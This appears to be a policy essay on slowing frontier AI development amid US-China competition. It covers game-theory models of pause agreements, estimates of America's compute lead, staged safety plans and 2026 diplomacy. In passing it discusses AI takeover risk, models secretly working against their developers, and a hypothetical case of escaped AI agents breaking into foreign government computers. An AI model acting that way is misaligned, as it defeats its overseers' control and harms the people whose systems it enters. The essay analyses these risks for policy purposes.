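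A law limiting the speed of AI development would largely avoid the problem, since companies could obey it without making a deal with their rivals. It would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement. But it would be hard to pass, because the president and the Speaker of the House both opposed a compulsory slowdown that autumn.

### Would companies keep an agreement?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. If that describes the AI race, a voluntary agreement will fail.

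*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a more hopeful result under certain conditions. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

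A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety research, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk. When the danger of disaster is a constant λ, pacing pays both firms better than racing if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose profits grow by 4 per cent a month when both firms race, and safety research moves at half the firms' full speed. Racing then adds 2 percentage points to monthly profit growth, so the firms do better by pacing if the monthly chance of disaster is above 2 per cent.

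Each firm must also resist pulling ahead alone. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome, so an agreement to slow down won't last. When the danger is high, only slowing down is stable. At levels in between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A public agreement could be most useful in that range, because two firms that trust each other to slow down have no reason to break it. Faster safety research makes slowing down easier to sustain, but it never rules out both firms racing because each expects the other to.

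All of this assumes each firm can see what the other is doing. If one speeds up, the other races to catch up, so cheating gains little. But companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between when a firm builds a capability and when its rival sees it. The longer the delay, the further a cheating firm can get before its rival responds, and the more attractive cheating becomes.

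If two firms have agreed to work at half speed and one secretly works at full speed, its head start grows by half a month of full-speed progress for every month it goes undetected. If it is caught after one month, it leads by two weeks. If it is caught after six months, it leads by three months, which is longer than Google took to match Fable 5.1.

The model has only two firms, and a third American company would give each of the others one more competitor to watch. The model also assumes that safety research advances regardless of what the firms do, and it leaves out any rival that stays out of the agreement, as a Chinese developer might. But the firms in the model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so companies that also cared about the rest of the world would find it easier to cooperate.

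If agreements fail because of hidden progress, the rules about who sees a company's internal models matter as much as the limit on how fast it can develop them. Restricting a release while research continues, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, can make the problem worse by hiding progress from rivals for longer. Embedded evaluators could help if they were free to tell a regulator or the other companies about a breach. Under the White House Accord, outside auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and rivals would not necessarily hear about a breach.

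## How much of the national lead could be spent, and would that be enough?

If every American developer slowed down together, they could probably gain between a few months and a year for safety work before China caught up. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk from AI, but Lifland thinks safety needs many years, far more than the national lead could provide.

### Spending the lead in models but keeping the chips

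Parrack makes the most detailed case that America can slow down without too much harm to its national security. Parrack assumes, rather than argues, that slowing would make AI safer. Companies would cap the compute they use for research but keep selling their existing models. Parrack thinks the harm to national security would be tolerable because America's lead of a few months in models matters less than its lead of several years in compute, and slower research would not change who has the chips.

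Parrack puts the American lead in compute at nine to one for the whole country and about 3.5 to one between leading developers. If their models are equally capable, the 3.5-to-one lead lets the American developer do research about 1.9 times as fast. Speed therefore rises roughly with the square root of compute (3.5^0.51 ≈ 1.9), so a developer needs about four times the chips to double its speed.

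If both developers devote the same share of their chips to research, the American one can match its counterpart's speed with 29 per cent (1/3.5) of its research compute. In a year at that speed, it makes as much progress as it would have made in 6.3 months at full speed. It therefore gains 5.7 months of safety time without losing any of its lead.

The United States could also spend the lead itself. If American developers stopped until China drew level, they could then use 29 per cent of their research compute to keep pace and the rest for safety and security. If they instead used 57 per cent, twice as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, they would work about 1.4 times as fast and pull ahead again.

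Even if Chinese and American models were equally good, America could run far more copies. If China's compute is counted as 1, America's is 9. If China puts half its compute into research, it has 0.5 left to run AI for businesses and the armed forces. America could match that research with 0.5 and have 8.5 left, which is 17 times as much. If three American companies each matched it separately, America would have 15 times as much left. Parrack thinks this advantage would be enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. More defenders may not be enough, though, if the attacker's model can find flaws that the defenders' models can't.

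Other estimates of the compute lead are somewhat lower. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives America 77 per cent of compute capacity and China 12 per cent, a ratio of 6.4. *America and China*, an article from Stanford's Hoover Institution, puts the ratio at roughly seven. The argument still holds at these lower ratios. If the true ratio is 6.4 and the gap between leading developers is proportionally smaller, American research is 1.6 times as fast instead of 1.9, and matching China takes 40 per cent of research compute.

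### Three ways the compute argument could fail

Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its compute when America can't, export controls might fail during a slowdown, and America might lose its lead by accident.

If the leading Chinese developer pooled its domestic rivals' chips with its own and ended up with 3.5 times as much compute, it would do research as fast as the leading American developer. But China's total compute is a ninth of America's. Any American company with more than a ninth of America's compute would still have more than a project using every chip in China, and that project would have no chips left to serve customers. So pooling would probably make a slowdown use up more of America's lead, without making America slower than China when both are at full speed. America could also respond by pooling its own compute.

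A failure of export controls would be more serious. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites Institute for Progress projections of how much compute America and China would each add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington allowed the chip sales then under discussion, America would add only about twice as much.

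If America's overall advantage fell from nine times to two times, and the gap between leading developers shrank in proportion, the American developer would have about 0.8 times its rival's compute and its research would be about 12 per cent slower. The advantage would take a while to fall that far, because the projections cover one year's new chips and America would keep the chips it already has. A government that tracked chip sales could end the slowdown before the advantage was gone. The objection is therefore a good reason to make a slowdown depend on the controls, but a weaker reason never to start one.

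America could also fall behind by mistake, because estimates of the gap differ by months and China may be keeping some of its best models secret. The AI Futures Project answers that America can speed up again if China looks about to take the lead. By Parrack's figures, an American developer that discovered it was two months behind would need about 2.2 months at full speed to catch up.

That figure assumes that the better Chinese model doesn't speed up Chinese research. If it nearly doubled the speed, it would cancel America's advantage in compute, and America might not catch up at all. Models two months apart probably don't differ that much now, but they might once AI does most of the research. The same mistake could set America back by a few months if made early in the process, but permanently if made later.

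### Would China slow down too?

The national lead hasn't grown as Parrack's research speeds imply it should, so something must be bringing Chinese developers close to American speed. If they are copying American models and methods, an American slowdown would slow them too. If their own research is responsible, they wouldn't slow down, and American developers have less room to slow down than Parrack thinks.

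The AI Futures Project believes that copying explains much of China's pace. It puts the raw lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if America stopped. That implies that Chinese developers would move at between a third and two-thirds of their present speed without new American work to copy. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra gave similar figures in July, which imply that distillation has halved the lead, though both estimates are judgements.

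The forum post *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen that takes the idea further. According to the post, an early slowdown is "basically free" if American companies coordinate well but guard their secrets badly, and China advances mainly through leaks. American developers could then move at whatever speed China would reach on its own, and might never need a full pause.

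*America First*, a newsletter essay, also calls it very plausible that pacing American AI would slow open models from other countries. The essay relies on an independent researcher's rough estimate of what made Moonshot's models so good, and acknowledges that the researcher's confidence in that estimate is unclear.

There is also evidence that Chinese developers can make progress without America, though perhaps more slowly. Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts* cites two of DeepSeek's inventions: MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while running, and GRPO, which reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning. A company that can invent such methods won't stop making progress just because Anthropic does. But Epoch AI points out that if both sides benefit equally from a new method, a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold.

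Astral Codex Ten argues that Chinese models use compute no more efficiently than American ones, and that most advances in either country soon reach the other, sometimes by theft. If so, Chinese developers would lose a large source of new ideas when American research slowed.

The effect probably depends on how long the slowdown lasts. A Chinese developer six months behind can still learn from the American models already on sale, so it might close the first few months of the gap at its usual pace. It would slow down as it caught up and ran out of better models to copy. A two-month American pause might therefore hardly slow Chinese developers, but a year-long pause could slow them a lot. Nobody has seen this happen. When OpenAI stopped training for four weeks in autumn 2026, its American rivals kept releasing models that Chinese developers could copy.

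### What part of a six-month lead would buy

Suppose the national lead is six months and American developers, bound by a common rule, keep two months in reserve. That would leave four months for safety work, but the actual figure depends on which of these assumptions is right.

| Situation | Safety time before the reserve is reached |
|---|---|
| Both countries can work equally fast, and American developers stop | 4 months |
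| Chinese developers fall to half speed without new work to copy, and American developers stop | 8 months |
| American developers can work 1.9 times as fast, match China's speed for a year, then stop | About 10 months |
| The lead was really three months, and American developers stop | 1 month |
| China steals the best American model on the first day | None |

The half speed in the second row comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need a year to cover a gap of four to eight months. At that speed, the two-month reserve would also last four months. The third row is the four-month stop plus 5.7 months from a year at China's speed.

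The size of the reserve matters as much as some of these assumptions. In 2025, Amodei in effect suggested using a quarter of the lead, which here is only six weeks. At that rate, America would need a four-year lead to gain one year for safety. Greenblatt and Larsen would have a leading developer use most of its lead.

### How much time does safety need?

None of the situations in the table gives a full year. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" used for alignment could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. He also wrote that a coordinated slowdown could provide this time without America losing its lead. That is possible if American developers have a lot of speed to spare or if China slows down too, but the national lead alone is too short.

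Lifland thinks Amodei is too optimistic about what a slowdown in one country could do. He reads Amodei's November essay as implying that good choices at home could make the risk very small, with little help from abroad. Lifland doubts that researchers are just a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent AI, even if AI models do much of the research. He concludes that the slowdown must last many years, which probably requires an agreement with China.

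Part of this disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. In the AI Futures Project's illustrative example, America cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75 per cent to about 40 per cent while staying ahead of China. That would be the kind of great reduction Amodei hopes for, but the remaining risk would still be far from very small. One or two years could therefore be extremely valuable but still not enough.

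Dean and Larsen propose a 15 per cent cap on capability research. They think the year it would gain is most likely too short to prevent a takeover, and they want governments to use that year to agree on something that lasts longer.

Greenblatt's plans, first published in 2025, cover different amounts of time and political will.

| Plan | Who is willing to slow down | Time available |
|---|---|---|
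| A | America and China, under an agreement | About ten years at the level of top human experts |
| B | The US government, which also tries to slow China | As long as America can stay ahead |
| C | The leading company, or a government that regulates its own companies but won't sabotage China's | 1 to 12 months |
| D | Nobody in charge of the leading company | Little or none |

A common rule for American developers that used up a lead of three to eight months would fall under Plan C. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* describes how a careful developer would use the time:

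1. **Prepare** while AI models are too weak to be a major threat or to speed up safety research very much.
2. **Keep building** once they can speed it up, while taking precautions against models that secretly work against their developers.
3. **Pause** when the models are capable enough to take over AI research and safety research, if only people could trust them. Spend most of the lead on making them trustworthy.
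4. **Hand over** the work to the models, which then use the rest of the lead to build safe successors before a rival catches up.

The pause comes late because better models can do more safety research each month. Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some extra danger before the pause to make it longer. They say an AI takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome of Plan C, because a lead of a year or less doesn't give enough time.

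They also consider a more drastic option for a developer in this position. It could stop for good, let its rivals pass, put everything into safety research and offer the results to whoever was ahead. They think chief executives are very unlikely to accept this, and that the leading developer might not use the results properly.

Plan A allows much more time. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write parts of the plan, America and China would let AI reach the level of the best human experts by the mid-2030s and hold it there. Those systems would then work on alignment inside guarded data centres for about ten years.

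The plan doesn't allow much longer than that, because delay has its own dangers. Agreements between rival countries can collapse, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country might also hide about 1.5 per cent of its chips from inspectors. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project with those chips would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

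These estimates don't come from independent groups. Lifland, Greenblatt, Larsen and Dean all helped write *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that set out Plan A. Amodei's company would lose more money from a ten-year delay than from a one-year delay. Nobody can work out how long alignment will take, because researchers don't yet know what the solution looks like.

A longer national lead would give enough time for safety only if Amodei is right about how much is needed. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible by 2028. Spending almost all of it would provide the year or two that Amodei wants, but that is well short of the many years that Lifland thinks necessary.

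### Is a slowdown a gift to China?

Some critics think America should not spend any of its lead. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a country can win the AI race either by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan would make both harder for America.

The argument about open models has some merit. Amodei wants inspectors and tests before release, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. China already leads in open models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. But China took that lead while American developers were working at full speed. The leading American companies choose to sell closed models, so slowing their development of new ones would do little to change who leads in open models. Rules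 on release could matter more, especially if they also covered weaker American models.

The argument about superintelligence is harder to answer. In a Washington Post column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) opposes a freeze on AI development. He writes that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles during the Cold War, America could have caught up by building more. But better AI helps to build still better AI, and the column quotes Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, a company that makes AI-driven weapons, who warns that a country that fell behind might never catch up.

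However, China has stayed within months of America with far fewer chips, rather than falling further behind every year, so being ahead is not yet enough to keep a rival from catching up. Copying is the most likely reason, and America could copy too. If a Chinese company released a better open-weight model, American developers could download it the same day. They couldn't do this if the company kept the model secret, as Chinese companies have begun to do with some of their best models.

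Brose's warning is also about losing the lead rather than using part of it. A country that uses four months of a six-month lead is still two months ahead. Amodei's plan also differs from what Brose warns about, because it would slow the training of new models without halting it.

The warning is more convincing for a pause late in the process, when a small lead might grow quickly. But Greenblatt and Larsen want to spend most of the lead then, because safety research would be most productive. An earlier pause would make a mistake about China easier to correct, but it would give researchers weaker models to study. American developers could reduce this tradeoff by matching China's speed early on, if they have speed to spare, and saving their lead for the late pause.

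Continuing at full speed could also help China. Parrack argues, citing a 2024 RAND study, that frontier developers are not on course to protect their models from a foreign state and would probably need help to do so. If China can steal a model as soon as it is finished, an American company that races ahead is also doing research for China. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing capability work while rushing to improve security could leave America with a larger lead at the most dangerous stage. This works only if the companies use the time to improve security.

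Parrack adds that a steadier pace might not slow progress much overall, because accidents also cause delays. OpenAI paused twice, for about six weeks in total, and had to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. But Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 per cent cap would lose about a year, so a company would have to avoid a lot of accidents to make up for it.

Critics sometimes use the same argument against much milder rules. Astral Codex Ten estimated that laws requiring companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report the results add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model. Future demands might add another 1 per cent. If America could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, it could still train one about 9.8 times as large under those rules. Allowing more chip exports would reduce the advantage far more, yet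 some officials support those exports while opposing safety rules because of China. This is a good answer to people who say that any regulation will lose the race, but it doesn't show that a real slowdown would have little effect on the lead, since a cap on research would reduce the lead by far more than 2 per cent.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A slightly better model doesn't automatically give a country military control over others, because factories, energy, allies and supplies matter too. Bauschard asks why a country would still be able to control an AI it had built if that AI were powerful enough to outweigh all of those. The critics' case depends on answering that question. If the chance of losing control at full speed is near 75 per cent,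 reaching superintelligence a few months before China would usually mean that America caused the disaster first.

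## Does seeking a larger lead make China race harder?

Seeking a larger lead might make China race harder, and even a moderate response would cancel much of the gain. Suppose the national lead is eight months and tighter controls would add six. At their present speed, Chinese developers would need 14 months to reach America's current level. If Beijing pooled chips and money to help them move a third faster, they would need 10.5 months, leaving only 2.5 of the six extra months. If they moved more than 75 per cent faster, the lead would be shorter than the original eight months.

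Nobody has measured how Beijing responds to the size of the lead. Anthropic thinks a large lead makes China more willing to cooperate on safety, while critics think trying to build one could provoke a race, sabotage or war. Events in 2026 don't clearly support either side. The US and China agreed on a hotline for AI incidents and on human control of military decisions while the US was tightening its chip controls, but neither agreed to slow down.

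### Negotiating from far ahead

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and wrote in its May 2026 paper that the prospects for such talks "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". In its favourable scenario for 2028, the lead attracts allies and customers to American AI, and America can then use its position to press Beijing for cooperation on AI governance and trade. Anthropic also expects a large lead to deter aggression.

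This is close to Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate once America is clearly going to win. He proposed that America offer non-interference and a share of the benefits. Anthropic's paper doesn't explain what America would offer, or why a government that is far behind would trust the leader to keep its word.

### Why a rival might not wait

In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) replied that the reasons for such a race are also reasons to avoid it. A country would race to superintelligence because it expected the winner to gain a decisive military advantage, but a rival that expected the same would have a strong reason to stop the project, by force if necessary. A system powerful enough to defeat a nuclear state might also be too powerful for its builders to control, and anyone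 who did control it could use it against democracy at home.

Katzke and Futerman therefore call the race a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would rather stop if the other stops, and races only because it fears the other won't.

Their argument is strongest against an open bid for dominance. A company selling a model six months ahead of its Chinese competitor's is not obviously bidding for dominance, and neither is a government that wants six months for safety tests. But Beijing would have to believe that the lead had no other purpose.

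In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, base a policy on the threat of sabotage. They expect any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence to face attacks on its AI projects. These would start with spying and cyberattacks and might end with strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the threat could deter such bids. They still want America to compete, for example by making more chips at home.

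They fear that without some such restraint, officials would accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote this warning and share the fear, but are less sure that anyone would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to stop it. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another's data centres over work that looks harmless.

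They think an attack becomes more likely if one side's AI is visibly improving itself very quickly. They point out that America risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to avoid a shift in power. Taiwan could be another flashpoint because of its chip factories. Misjudgement is also more likely than with older weapons, because nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles and planes.

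If they are right about timing, the threat of attack complicates the plan to save most of the lead for one long pause near the end, because Beijing would then have the most reason to fear the AI that America was about to finish. A leader that paused then would need to show that it had stopped, which is difficult if it keeps its best models secret to prevent theft.

### Is China racing already?

The harm from provoking China depends partly on how hard it is already racing. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of a Chinese dash for superintelligence, at least in public, and they don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the claim that China is racing for lasting dominance through superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. But they warn that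 China may feel forced to race if that claim becomes widely accepted.

Some Chinese companies want superintelligence. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, announced a plan to pursue it with more than $53 billion of investment. Anthropic reports that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and the government's AI+ Initiative gives high priority to using AI throughout the economy and the state. A country can spend heavily on AI for those purposes without trying to be the first to reach superintelligence.

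Beijing's treatment of American chips also suggests that speed isn't its only aim. If it cared only about having the best possible model next year, it would presumably have let companies import the H200s it held back in 2026. Bessent attributed the shortage of Chinese orders to China's attempt to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Beijing may be preparing for a longer contest in which America can't cut off China's chip supply. Such a plan would do little to shorten America's lead in 2027 but could shorten it a great deal later.

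China probably has room to speed up, then, and a race could also make its developers less careful. Anthropic acknowledges that a growing number of Chinese researchers and policy experts worry about AI safety, but says this concern hasn't brought Chinese companies' practices up to American standards. None of the 13 leading developers in its 2025 count had published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In April 2026, an independent assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about such weapons far less often than American frontier models did. Anthropic competes with these companies and chose the examples, though outside testers produced the refusal results.

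### How Chinese commentators read the calls to slow down

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he also supported continued chip controls and stronger measures against distillation, and wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". Chinese state media focused on those parts. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) agreed that AI safety needs global discussion, but concluded that the American companies wanted to protect their market position.

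Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the front-runners were trying to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University said that tests and audits would burden smaller companies more than the leaders. Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics saw the safety argument as cover for preserving American "technological hegemony".

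The newspaper also compared what the companies said with what they did. Amodei's essay appeared a day after reports that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares. Anthropic had signed enormous contracts for compute and had not slowed its own work. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month.

China's Foreign Ministry was more restrained. Asked about Amodei's view of a Chinese lead, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for open and inclusive development of AI and said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance.

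Global Times is a state-run newspaper with an interest in discrediting export controls, so its choice of analysts is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. Some of the criticism is still reasonable, and American critics such as David Sacks made much the same complaint. An offer to slow down together is less convincing when the country making it also plans to keep the other behind.

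### A model of two countries

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the choice facing two governments. Each either races to superintelligence or joins a moratorium, a pause for maximum safety. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for both countries. If the winner paused, there is none. The model has four main quantities:

- Δ is the leader's advantage, which combines compute, research progress and economic size.
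- W is how much better it is to win than to lose. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W.
- C is the cost of catastrophe on the same scale. At C = 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- σ is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less an advantage in capability decides who wins.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

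P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

In this model, a moratorium makes the race safe but doesn't end it. The leader is still more likely to win, so the country that is behind agrees to a safer race that it will probably lose.

Racing while the other side pauses multiplies a country's odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. With σ = 0.1, this multiplier is about 4.5. If the leader's advantage is also 0.1, it has a 73 per cent chance of winning when both pause, which it could raise to 92 per cent by racing alone. The country behind could raise its own chance from 27 to 62 per cent in the same way. It therefore has more to gain by breaking an agreement to pause, 35 percentage points compared with the leader's 19.

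If its rival is pausing, a country prefers to pause as well when

C ≥ (W / 0.15)(1 − e^(−B)) q − 1,

where q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. For the country behind, q rises as the leader pulls away, so it must fear catastrophe more before it will keep to an agreement. For the leader, q falls.

A second formula covers a country whose rival is racing:

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15)(e^B − 1) q − 1.

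This threshold is always higher because the country risks being overtaken. The table applies both formulas to a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ = 0.1.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Both race for certain | A joint pause can last | Both pause for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | C below 1.6 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | C below 2.8 | C above 2.8 | C above 4.3 |
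| 0.2 | 88% | C below 1.4 | C above 3.6 | C above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible results into four "worlds". In Preemption both countries race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust they could settle into either racing or pausing together, depending on what each expects the other to do. When neither country is ahead, this is the result at every cost between 1.6 and 8.9. In Subversion the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it. When the leader's advantage is 0.2, this happens at costs between 1.4 and 3.6.

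A larger lead can therefore help or hurt an agreement. At a cost of 2, evenly matched countries could keep a joint pause if they trusted each other. If one country had an advantage of 0.1, both would race, and if it had an advantage of 0.2, only the leader would pause. At a cost of 5, evenly matched countries might still race out of mistrust, but both would pause if one had either of those advantages. The lead helps at this higher cost because the leader is safe enough to pause whatever its rival does, and the rival is frightened enough to pause too.

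In the model, then, Anthropic's claim is correct only if both governments are already very worried about catastrophe. If they are only moderately worried, a larger lead removes the lagging country's reason to cooperate.

Making defeat less painful makes a joint pause easier to sustain in every case. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the lowest cost at which a pause can last falls from 3.6 to 2.2 when one country has an advantage of 0.2, and from 1.6 to 0.8 when the countries are level. An American promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore offset much of the harm that a larger lead does to negotiations, if Beijing believed it. More uncertainty also helps. Doubling σ lowers the threshold for level countries from 1.6 to about 0.8, because breaking the agreement then improves a country's odds less.

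The results are useful for showing the direction of an effect, but nobody can say how many months an advantage of 0.1 represents. Each government also chooses only once in the model, whereas in reality the leading country could pause for a month, watch what its rival did and then resume.

### How worried is each government?

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled superintelligence is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. They point to open letters, American polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI and the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit that year. But Trump has since revoked Biden's order and called the danger a hoax in September 2026. Most of this evidence is also American or British, and China's fear matters most in their model, because the country behind is harder to persuade.

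Other theorists doubt that more fear would help. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster ruins both sides. A country suffers the same ruin whether it or its rival deploys an unsafe system, so the ruin cancels out of its decision whether to wait. Making the disaster worse therefore doesn't slow anyone down. It even widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", where countries deploy although they expect the result to be harmful overall.

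The two models differ on whether one country can make the world safer by holding back alone. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that pauses may still win, and if it does there is no catastrophe. Tan assumes that a rival already in the race will deploy anyway. That seems too pessimistic when the leader is far ahead, because its rival may have nothing to deploy for months, but it could be right when two countries are nearly level at the end of the race.

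Tan distinguishes this from a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the countries choose before the race begins and cooperation can last once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. If timing explains the different results, America and China have more to gain from an early agreement than from waiting until either has a commanding lead. Tan also finds that sharing the prize reduces the pressure to deploy first, as lowering W does in the other model.

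### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. After the May meeting in Beijing, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At the September summit in Washington, the governments named it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and added the hotline.

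*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House described the hotline as a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that China's statement was a single page with few details and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Some experts still valued the working groups, which could stop a dispute from escalating.

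If something like OpenAI's July accident happened again and escaped American AI agents broke into Chinese government computers, Washington could use a hotline to tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. This would reduce the danger of war but would not give anyone more time for alignment research.

At the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Xi also called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). He had made the same point about human control in Washington. Xi expressed more concern than Trump showed in public, but endorsing human control commits Beijing to very little.

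AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department moved to tighten its limits on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The two countries still reached an agreement on military AI, which is some evidence that America can tighten controls and negotiate at the same time. But the meeting was a weak test of this, because neither president had to agree to slow AI development. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the new restrictions to strain the improved relationship.

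Bessent told CNBC that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Given these views, a longer lead would be unlikely to make Washington offer to slow down, even if Beijing were willing to listen.

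China may also have its own reasons to talk. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that in an earlier round of AI talks, Beijing mainly wanted to stabilise relations, as it had with climate talks, while Washington wanted to manage specific risks. If so, cooperation may depend more on the general state of relations than on whose models are ahead. The 2026 agreements are consistent with this, since the American lead showed no clear growth that year.

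### Bargain first or pause first?

Amodei would try to bring China under similar limits on the speed of AI development while keeping export controls in place. The AI Futures Project would have America pause first to show it is serious, then negotiate.

Amodei's order of steps is safer if Beijing refuses to slow down. America would still have its advantage in chips and could speed up again. It could also offer to relax some controls in return for a slowdown that inspectors could check. But Chinese analysts cite the controls in his plan as proof that safety is a pretext, and until American companies slow down, Beijing has only their word that they would.

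A pause would answer that complaint. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, it works when the main obstacle is mistrust. If the cost of catastrophe is 3 and neither country leads, China would follow an American pause. With an American advantage of 0.2, China would race, hoping to overtake. By pausing first, the United States would therefore be gambling that Beijing fears catastrophe enough to follow, and it would use up some of its lead before talks begin.

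America could limit the risk by pausing for a fixed time and keeping its chip controls throughout. With a lead of eight months, it could pause for two, invite Chinese experts to verify the pause, and still be about six months ahead if China did not reciprocate. With a lead of three months, the same pause would leave it one month ahead. A longer lead makes such an offer less risky, which is a better argument for Anthropic's position than the leverage Anthropic describes.

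A pause would have to be large enough for Beijing to notice. OpenAI's stops in 2026 were for repairs after an accident, and Anthropic's voluntary delays were very short. Neither gives China much reason to think that American developers would give up part of their lead for safety.
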